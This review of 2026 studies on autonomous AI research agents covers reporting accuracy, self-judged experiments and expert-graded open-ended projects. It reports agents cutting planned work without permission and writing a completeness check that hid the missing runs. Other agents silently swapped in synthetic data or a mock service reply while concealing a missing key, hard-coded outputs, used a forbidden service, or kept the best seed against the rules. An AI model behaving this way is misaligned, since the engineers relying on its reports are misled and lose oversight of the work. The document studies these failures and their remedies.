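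The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable. More than half of the results it did not certify were also traceable, so a failure to certify does not show that a claim is false. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passages and the best matches. It accepted 95% of the traceable results, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among claims not used to tune the methods, the checker and Claude both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

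Even a certified number may come from a flawed experiment, or from a script that simply wrote an invented value to a result file.

### Smaller experiments reported as full ones

A paper can report its results correctly and still misdescribe the experiment. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge noted one paper that claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and another that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. An engineer might consider either difference minor, but would need to know about it to decide.

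Some reductions in the planned work seem to start as mistakes. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 logs and found that in 21 the agent had reduced the work without permission. They also describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed several targets and said so in its paper. The run failed the task, but the admission let a reader judge the result.

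Agents also make substitutions when something breaks. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning experiments. By their measure, 93% of the attempts ran successfully, but only 13 of the 30 were free of shortcuts. Sixteen were incomplete, and in six the agent had silently changed the experimental setup. In one attempt, on the summarisation model PEGASUS, the agent failed to download the pretrained weights and trained from scratch, which made the comparison with the original invalid. In another, the agent had to build a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. The part that writes the answers would not run, so the agent replaced it with a search for exact matches and still obtained the expected scores.

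The 17 attempts with problems include some that saved correct results under the wrong label and others whose experiments were too small to show a method's advantage, so 57% is not the rate of false reporting. Even so, the gap between 93% and 43% means that an engineer learns little from a program finishing without an error.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, studied reports from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. Of 188 released projects, 92 lacked code, data or other material needed for an audit. The researchers used three Claude models to search the remaining 96 for discrepancies between code and report, and three of the researchers checked the findings. The code and report disagreed in 28 projects (29%). The algorithm differed substantially from its description in ten, and test data or labels had leaked into development in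 seven. One project had hard-coded results, and none had a fabricated dataset.

The researchers also reran the experiments and reproduced the reported figures in 33 projects. The reports for eight of those 33 (24%) still misdescribed the work, compared with 32% of reports for the other 63. In one project, the agent credited a lower prediction error to a particular way of adding features, but the code used a different technique. Reproducing a number is therefore only weak evidence that the report correctly explains how it was produced. Failure to reproduce a number is also hard to interpret, because most failures had practical causes such as missing files.

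### Obstacles left out

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. If a data file is missing and the agent works around it, the engineer needs to know, even if the final number is correct. Yang and colleagues describe a task that required Qwen 3.5 to call Anthropic's model service, although no access key was available. The agent wrote an imitation of the service's reply, including a message identifier and usage figures. It then delivered its analysis as if the call had succeeded, without mentioning the missing key.

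The researchers also tested how instructions affect disclosure, in an experiment on their three missing-data tasks. Their standard prompt forbade agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. They ran seven models three times on each task with that prompt, and again without it:

| | Standard prompt | Without the pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
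| Agent did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Removing the pressure made agents much more likely to disclose the substitution but no less likely to make it. According to the paper's abstract, all seven models generate synthetic data in these tasks, which suggests a higher rate than the about 57% found in the repeated runs.

Disclosure helps only if the engineer is sure to see it. Yang and colleagues describe agents that mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left their main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. An engineer can reasonably ask the agent to list failed runs, missing files and changes of plan at the top of its report, and make clear that "I could not complete this" is an acceptable answer. The experiment removed pressure without adding such a request, but it suggests that instructions can improve disclosure even when they don't prevent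 the substitution.

### Which proposed causes have evidence

The prompt experiment tests causation, because the researchers changed one part of the instructions and kept the tasks the same. The test is small, though. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task nearly always led to the same decision about synthetic data, so the evidence is closer to 21 independent cases than to 63. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining tendency to training that rewards models for finishing tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

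Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of their instructions. The PRBench tasks prohibited hard-coded outputs, but agents produced them after long periods of coding and debugging. The agent in PostTrainBench that used a forbidden service hours after noting the rule may also have lost track of it. But an agent could remember a rule and still break it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the rule late in some runs and comparing them with the others, but Qiu and colleagues did not do this.

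The evidence counts against run length as a general explanation for inaccuracy. In *Into the Unknown*, the median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity check and 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the slower agents were also the weaker ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the task, the association almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues likewise found no meaningful relationship when they compared runs by the same agent. However, hours are only a rough guide to how much information an agent has lost from its context.

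Limited time and computing resources may also cause some shortcuts, but they can't explain all of them. Yu and colleagues blame many incomplete experiments on time and memory limits. In *Into the Unknown*, however, agents made unauthorised reductions even though they had no time limit and, for six of the 15 problems, had eight powerful graphics processors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose a more ordinary cause for misattribution, which is that agents retype numbers instead of inserting them from result files. They expect automatic insertion to remove most of the errors they saw, but they did not test it. It should at least prevent copying mistakes, though an agent can still insert the wrong entry. Systems such as EviBound instead use a verification gate, which blocks a claim until a separate check finds evidence for it.

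### Current agents and ordinary work

The rates vary so much between agents that an average over several models says little about any one of them. The table combines the judge's results for *Into the Unknown* with those of the automatic checker:

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Numbers certified by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
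| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed to have completed work in one paper, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 5 and 12 for Kimi K3. A failure rate of 114 in 135 is too high an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which failed 4 times in 15.

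The judge and the checker disagree about Claude Opus 5.5. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge examined only a few headline numbers per paper, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, while much of the rest was harder to trace. The checker's percentages are also uncertain. After weighting, it recovered only about a third of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample, so it could have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers only if it worked much better on that agent's files. Part of the difference between agents may come from how clearly they label their results. The GPT-6 Astra figure also comes from only four papers.

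GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-ranked agent, so its grading may have been biased. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them and GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, but both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the most accurate.

OpenAI's own tests also suggest improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though those flags cover much more than false reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

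Misconduct rates depend on the type of task as much as on the age of the model. SciIntegrity-Bench found a 15.6% misconduct rate on tasks that could not be completed honestly, using a prompt that forbade agents to report failure. If a hypothetical one in 20 ordinary jobs were also impossible to complete honestly, and agents behaved the same way, about 0.8% of jobs would involve this kind of misconduct. A team would have to estimate how often its own jobs are impossible. Ordinary work also has lesser obstacles, such as a failed download, that may lead an agent to substitute something easier.

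AutoSOTA's projects are closer to ordinary machine-learning work, because the agent starts from a published method and tries to raise its score. Of the auditable projects, 29% had a discrepancy, but only one in 96 had hard-coded results. Shen and colleagues had to exclude nearly half of the released projects, and they caution that the released projects may not be typical of the system's work.

Longer reports also give more opportunities for error. The papers that the checker processed contained an average of 147 numbers with at least two significant digits, while a completion report on a fine-tuning job may contain five. An engineer could trace all five by hand. The evidence from AutoSOTA suggests also comparing the method description with the code and checking for leaked test data, even when the final accuracy can be reproduced.

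## How agents judge their own experiments in long runs

Every number in a completion report can be correct even when the report's conclusion rests on a mistaken judgment. In a long run, an agent may try dozens of changes, decide after each one whether it helped, and use that decision to plan the next experiment. Several 2026 studies extract these decisions from logs and compare them with measured results. They find that agents often mistake chance gains for real improvements.

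### Why the best of twenty looks better than it is

Suppose the agent on the fine-tuning job tries 20 equally good configurations and trains each with one seed, so their accuracies differ only by luck. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best of the 20 will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, the winner looks about 0.9 points better than a typical configuration. If the agent trains it again with a new seed, the expected advantage is zero.

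Training every configuration with three seeds and comparing the averages shrinks the false gain by a factor of √3, to about 0.5 points. Rerunning only the winner takes less compute, but the agent then has to leave out the score that made it the winner, because averaging that score with two new ones would keep a third of the false gain.

Many agents test one change at a time and keep it if it beats the best score so far. If all the configurations are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the second has a 1/2 chance of setting a new best, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. Over 20 configurations, that gives an average of 2.6 new bests after the first. The log would typically show two or three "improvements" and a rising best score, even though no configuration was better than the first. The rule can also reject good changes, because a small real gain may not beat a best score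 set by luck.

Configurations do differ in true performance, so part of an apparent gain is usually real. If the true differences have variance τ² and the seeds add variance σ², then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's apparent advantage is real. When the seeds' standard deviation is twice that of the true differences, this fraction is only a fifth. The overestimate is negligible when training noise is tiny, as it was in the flight-delay study.

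### How Open-Endedness Bench extracts verdicts

In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) developed a scoring method that ignores an agent's final result and assesses how it handled evidence. They applied it to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. Of these runs, 91 came from PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models; 20 from Chip-Bench, where they optimise a hardware design; and eight from the nanoGPT speedrun, where they try to train a small language model faster than the current record.

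A program first converts each log into a common format. A language model, usually GLM-5.3, then reads five steps at a time and notes what the agent did and what it stated, such as a belief or a prediction. Each note must quote the log, and the program discards any note whose quote does not appear there word for word. The model judges three times whether a particular experiment tests a particular statement, and the majority answer is used. The program then links statements to experiments and does the counting. Only the result of an executed action can support or contradict a statement, so an agent earns no credit for just writing down hypotheses.

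An experiment ends in a verdict when the agent reads the result and says what it shows. On PostTrainBench, 37% of the 6,115 experiments ended in a verdict that the agent never withdrew. The share was 24% on Chip-Bench and 85% on the speedrun.

The low figure for PostTrainBench leaves out 63% of results, but agents may have judged some of these. Some logs omit the model's reasoning, so Shi and colleagues can't tell whether an agent made no judgment or made one that wasn't recorded. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 out of 1 on the measure that includes lasting verdicts, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, and missing reasoning probably explains much of that difference. An agent that correctly withdraws a verdict after finding a bug also lowers the figure.

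### How often "improved" was true

To check the agents' verdicts, the researchers needed a logged result for every experiment. They had these for 310 speedrun experiments and 150 Chip-Bench experiments, from only 16 runs in total. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the run's best result so far.

| Agent's verdict | Real improvement: speedrun | Real improvement: Chip-Bench | Later experiment built on it: speedrun | Later experiment built on it: Chip-Bench |
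|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, experiments that agents judged to be improvements were much more likely than the others to be real improvements, but about five in six of them were not. Shi and colleagues explain that rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most deliberate changes did. Agents nearly always built on these supposed improvements, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended one that was not real.

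On Chip-Bench, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than those they did not comment on, and a fifth of the experiments they dismissed had set a new best result.

The test may be too strict in some cases, because an agent can correctly conclude that a change beat its control even if the result falls short of the run's best. It may also be too lenient, because a logged result from a single seed can be due to luck. The researchers did not test the verdicts on PostTrainBench, so the 16% and 29% are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning jobs.

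PostTrainBench does include examples of agents exploiting noise. In three of the four rule violations by GPT models, the agent reran one recipe with different seeds and kept the best score, which is the same selection effect within a single configuration.

Runs that tested more new ideas in their second half tended to rank higher on their task (a correlation of 0.53), while the number of steps was unrelated to rank. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later attempts at an idea used 36% of the experiments and produced 10% of the real gain. These findings don't prove that trying new ideas causes better results. When the same model ran the same task twice, the better run had tested more new ideas in its second half in 11 of 16 pairs, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten.

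### What people do and agents leave out

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people on Kaggle competitions. They reconstructed 4,465 public notebook histories from 134 competitions and ran two agents, Codex and MLEvolve, on seven of those competitions. Codex edits a single working directory, while MLEvolve keeps a tree of alternative solutions. Both used the small model GPT-5.4 mini, and each run had 12 hours. The main comparison covers 430 human histories, ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches.

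The researchers treated each history as a series of saved versions. They labelled each version by the kind of work in the code, and each change by its action, apparent purpose, size and effect on the score. GPT-5.4 mini labelled a sample, and two smaller models trained on those labels handled the rest of the 151,088 versions. The researchers checked 100 of the purpose labels by hand and agreed with 81.

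Both agents reran unchanged code to verify results about a tenth as often as people did. MLEvolve often averaged predictions over several seeds, but averaging is a way to improve a model and doesn't check whether an earlier gain was real.

The agents also almost never returned to an approach they had abandoned. The stronger human competitors did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 opportunities, and MLEvolve never did in 344. Codex recovered from 89% of its drops in score, compared with 79% for the stronger competitors, but it did so by adjusting its current solution. An agent that wrongly rejects an idea is therefore unlikely to try it again.

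The comparison has limits. People worked for days or weeks, and their public notebooks leave out whatever they tried in private. One Codex run supplied 1,017 of the 1,695 Codex changes, though Yan and colleagues account for this in their error estimates. A larger model might also behave differently.

### How a mistaken verdict carries forward

An agent that keeps a useless or harmful setting includes it in every later experiment. Both sides of each new comparison then use the setting, so none of these comparisons tests it. Every command succeeds and every number is correct, so the log gives the agent no reason to recheck the setting.

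Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 successive experiments on an image classifier. The agent kept each change that beat the current best and discarded the rest. The researchers had suggested testing sensitivity to the seed, but the agent never did. When it moved from the dataset CIFAR-10 to the harder CIFAR-100 with a larger model, it silently kept its old settings. Three of them turned out to be wrong there:

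| Setting | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images (mixup) | removing it: +0.68 points | adding it: +0.77 points |
| Softening the training labels (label smoothing) | removing it: +0.13 points | adding it: +0.30 points |
| Not skipping random layers (no drop-path) | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute these reversals to the change of scale. For label smoothing, luck is another possible explanation, since 0.13 points is 13 images in 10,000. During one stretch the agent tried 29 changes and accepted six, with an average gain of 0.17 points. If all 29 had been worthless, the agent would still have accepted up to about three on average under its keep-if-better rule. Some of the six were probably real improvements, but the log doesn't show which.

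Wrongly rejecting a method can also affect later experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs in which Codex and Claude Code tried to improve the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model's weights. The agents did not always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, so they dropped methods that may only have needed different settings. The company gives SOAP as an example from the first round, and a form of SOAP was later part of both agents' best recipes.

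Mistakes can also pass from one agent to another. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI's account of a public model-training contest, describes agents that copied high-scoring but rule-breaking submissions and developed the same invalid ideas further.

### Remedies with experimental evidence

Taking evaluation out of the agent's hands has the best support. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this on 30 Kaggle competitions, with three runs of each. In the standard version of their system, a separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden data, and a second hidden set determines the final choice. In the comparison version, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. The figures show the average percentage of human competitors that the system outperformed:

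| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Chosen and reported by the agent | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Without the hidden evaluation, two more days of work brought no progress. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to lucky data splits and scoring bugs. One bug gave a faulty solution a perfect score, so no later solution could replace it. The second hidden set made little difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from scoring all candidates in the same way.

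Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found that reusing a validation set did little harm. On eight datasets, the gains that Claude agents made on validation data largely held on data they had never used. Agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. They did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 saved results from these runs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data.

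These results are compatible with the speedrun findings. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples and found that agents were often choosing between strategies that differed widely in performance. They also had new agents retrain the models from short descriptions, but counted a result as reproduced if it was no more than 5% worse. This test can't detect the false gains of a fraction of a percent that mislead agents in a speedrun.

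Instructions may also help. Yan and colleagues gave Codex a planning prompt with instructions to train repeatedly on different splits of the data, average over seeds, and check itself regularly. Scores improved in five of seven competitions. But in two of those five, the original run had scored close to zero or close to chance, so the prompt may mainly have prevented failed runs. Most conditions had only one run per competition, and the prompt combined too many instructions to show whether using several seeds helped.

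Agents can also correct earlier judgments by removing old components. Prime Intellect had agents take parts out of their finished recipes one at a time. In the most thorough round, removing harmful parts cut about 20 steps from a record of roughly 2,950, though the agent also retuned some settings.

### Repeat seeds and decision rules

The statistical justification for repeating runs with different seeds is stronger than the evidence for it. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 speedrun runs by 18 models. An agent could claim a record only after training its recipe with eight fixed seeds. The target loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.28, but the average across the seeds had to be below 3.27859 to reduce the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. A single training run would need a margin √8 times as large, about 0.004, for the same protection.

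Agents could still use fewer seeds in the experiments leading up to a claim. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one seed, while stronger ones repeated borderline results on three and used eight only when a record seemed likely. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent took its own measurement of the noise instead of relying on the figure supplied, and these runs produced most of the best results. However, stronger models may simply be better at everything, and Prime Intellect did not run the same model with and without the eight-seed rule. The rule also applies only to the claimed record. In Shi and colleagues' speedrun logs, which come from the same project, agents still based most of their follow-up experiments on false gains.

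A decision rule can also prevent losses that an average score hides. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve a model of wildfires while a separate language model reviewed its choices. Two candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. The reviewer rejected the higher-scoring one because it lost 0.086 on the regional score for northern forests, compared with 0.004 for the other. This is one clear case, and the paper leaves open how often such a review would change the outcome.

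Other rules are still proposals. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which the agent accepted each setting and retesting the most important settings when those conditions change. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a robot-navigation project that records the prediction and outcome of every experiment on a card that nobody can alter afterwards. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes that only a protected validation test should decide what counts as a discovery, and calls for a controlled comparison to test whether this reduces false discoveries.

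## Open-ended research projects graded by experts

Hidden test data and repeated seeds help only when a project has a score, and much delegated work has none. A program can check whether a fine-tuned model beats 82.0%. If the engineer instead asks why the model does worse on new customers' data, the agent must decide which explanations to test, what evidence would answer the question, and when to abandon an approach, and nobody can write a script in advance to grade those decisions.

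One substitute is a detailed checklist, such as the scientists' requirements in the study by Lee and colleagues. About half of that study's 15 problems were exploratory, such as finding where a theory in plasma physics stops making good predictions. But a checklist covers only the requirements its writers thought of, so an expert has to read the work to judge it as a whole.

### Peer review as a measure

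Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences because experts there already review research. The AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that such results are weak evidence of research ability.

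Reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, with each accepting about 12.5% that the other rejected. Since NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

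Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, which is equivalent to pass@k with a noisy grader. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* points out that the AI Scientist-v2's developers chose the most promising output to submit. An acceptance is stronger evidence when the developers also report their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research, of which three failed and one led to an accepted paper.

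*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reports all five of its evaluation runs, which removes the selection problem. AI reviewers who saw only the papers rated them at or near workshop level, but a reviewer with only the paper may miss serious faults, as Luo and colleagues found. Acceptance therefore shows that a paper can pass ordinary scrutiny, but not that its results are correct or that the agent could produce another like it.

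### How the shadow evaluations worked

Kirgis and colleagues developed a more demanding test called the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a strong paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published results for two papers submitted to NeurIPS.

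The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data using labelled examples in its input, without further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from those examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a change in the data makes the model less accurate, but not when the change is harmless.

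The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set the budgets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 for model fees, additional credit for graphics processors, and access to the open web. It could delegate work to sub-agents and check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also get reviews from a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

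The researchers intervened three times. They patched a fault in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to make them easier to read. They also extended the deadline from five days to six, after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated "weak reject".

The authors then graded the papers on the conference's scales:

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
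| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked the five main traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list. Because the agent had trained the model on text typical of each trait, the model might use more of those words even if the training had changed little else. Viet Nguyen's main criticism of the TabPFN paper was that the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that none could. The agent instead proposed an alarm that relied only on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only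 0.60 on real ones.

The reviewers also praised some of the agents' work. Both thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. Africa was interested in a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to misbehave more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### The engineering succeeded

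The agents ran hundreds of experiments, managed rented processors, collected outside reviews through a browser and email, and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the cause. The OpenClaw fault was the only technical obstacle that required human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

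The researchers also checked the model calls and code and found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent an experiment. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. In the TabPFN run, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. One agent saved an access token in its code repository, which is a security risk.

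### Five ways the research failed

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five recurring failures.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The personality agent set aside 42 hours to explore and planned to compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because a quick test looked good. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. These early tests can easily miss a real effect because they used small or artificial datasets. If a quick test detects a good idea only 40% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once will discard most of its good ones. Both agents also started with their most ambitious ideas, so they discarded those first.

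The agents did not change direction in response to criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and called the choice of traits "the friendliest possible case". The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They treated serious and minor objections alike, and both cited the most lenient outside tool in their final reports, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, so these reviews do not prove that AI can recognise good research.

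The agents were also bad at backtracking. They reran experiments and corrected errors, but neither switched to a new approach while there was plenty of time. After its early alarms failed, the TabPFN agent argued that an alarm of this kind could not exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The personality agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. It tried a new method only during the extra day, and that method failed after a nine-hour test. Both agents could have given the problem to a sub-agent that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely used sub-agents to start over.

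The instructions may partly explain this behaviour, because they required a paper and gave the agent no option to report that it had no worthwhile result. But Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour on different tasks. In 34 of the 64 logs they read, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement and then documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it.

Neither agent made good use of its resources. The personality agent spent just over a third of its budget for model fees and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although the researchers had encouraged them to use the rest. Both stopped with hours remaining, even though their own reviewer still rejected their papers. Kirgis and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that agents misjudge time because they learned from human writing, which reflects the much smaller amount of work that people can do in a few hours.

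Finally, the agents stopped following some of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its prepaid review from refine.ink, the strongest of the outside tools. Both agents ignored a rule to explore for 48 hours before writing, but this is weaker evidence because the rule allowed a sub-agent to waive the minimum.

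The researchers blame the loss of instructions when the scaffold compresses the context. The OpenClaw fault may also have contributed, because the patch for it reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other. Each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor and failed in similar ways.

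### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether the choice of model and scaffold explained the failures, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, a control program used another copy of the model to review the paper, then restarted the agent and gave it the review.

This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, which left little for a large test of the best one and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. But the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative result honestly, and found a dataset with a real change instead of relying on artificial ones.

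Kirgis and colleagues give no score from the original authors for this paper, so the comparison depends on their reading. The comparison still suggests that poor budgeting isn't specific to OpenClaw. It also shows that the same label can describe quite different behaviour, since a reminder to spend more would have helped the first two agents and harmed this one.

### How much two papers can show

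Two rejections are too few to estimate reliably how often agents would fail. At 95% confidence, no acceptances in two attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. NeurIPS also rejects most papers written by people. The low scores are more informative than the rejections, as are the similar failures that appear in both projects' logs and in Lee and colleagues' much larger sample.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa commented in passing in his review that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, which suggests that he at least had the comparison in mind. The reviewers also co-authored the evaluation. Some of the core team have publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, and they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the design and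 their reading of the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations.

Many of the criticisms don't depend on the graders' taste. Anyone can count the pages or see that the personality paper has no results figures in its main text. The study still lacks a human baseline. The original authors worked for months, and nobody knows what a capable researcher would have produced in six days. If graders scored papers that researchers wrote in six days alongside the agents' papers, without knowing which was which, they could separate the agents' weaknesses from the effect of the short deadline.

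A better scaffold might also help. In a *Nature* news story, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), some outside experts thought that stricter controls in the scaffold could fix some of the problems. The researchers had tried to improve theirs by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of two pilot runs, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. That was only one attempt, and the Codex run adds only one more data point.

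The most important reason for caution is that agents are clearly improving at this kind of work, so the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, are probably too pessimistic for current models. The researchers planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but had apparently not published any by early December 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the conditions specific to each project, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 84% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the success conditions on four of 15 papers.

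Choosing questions and finding new ideas still seem harder for agents than carrying out a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. They checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. An engineer may therefore get better results by choosing the question and delegating the experiments.

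### Open-world evaluations and the app experiment

Shadow evaluations are a type of open-world evaluation, a term used in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Open-world evaluations give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs closely instead of averaging scores over many tasks.

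Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Training on similar tasks can raise scores faster than it raises general ability. But an agent may also fail because it is blocked by a website's check for human users, or because its budget is too small. Spending $1,000 per attempt is feasible for one task but not for a benchmark with hundreds.

In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The test focused less on the programming than on the steps around it, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later.

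People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. After the team prompted it, the agent found a stored access key and continued.

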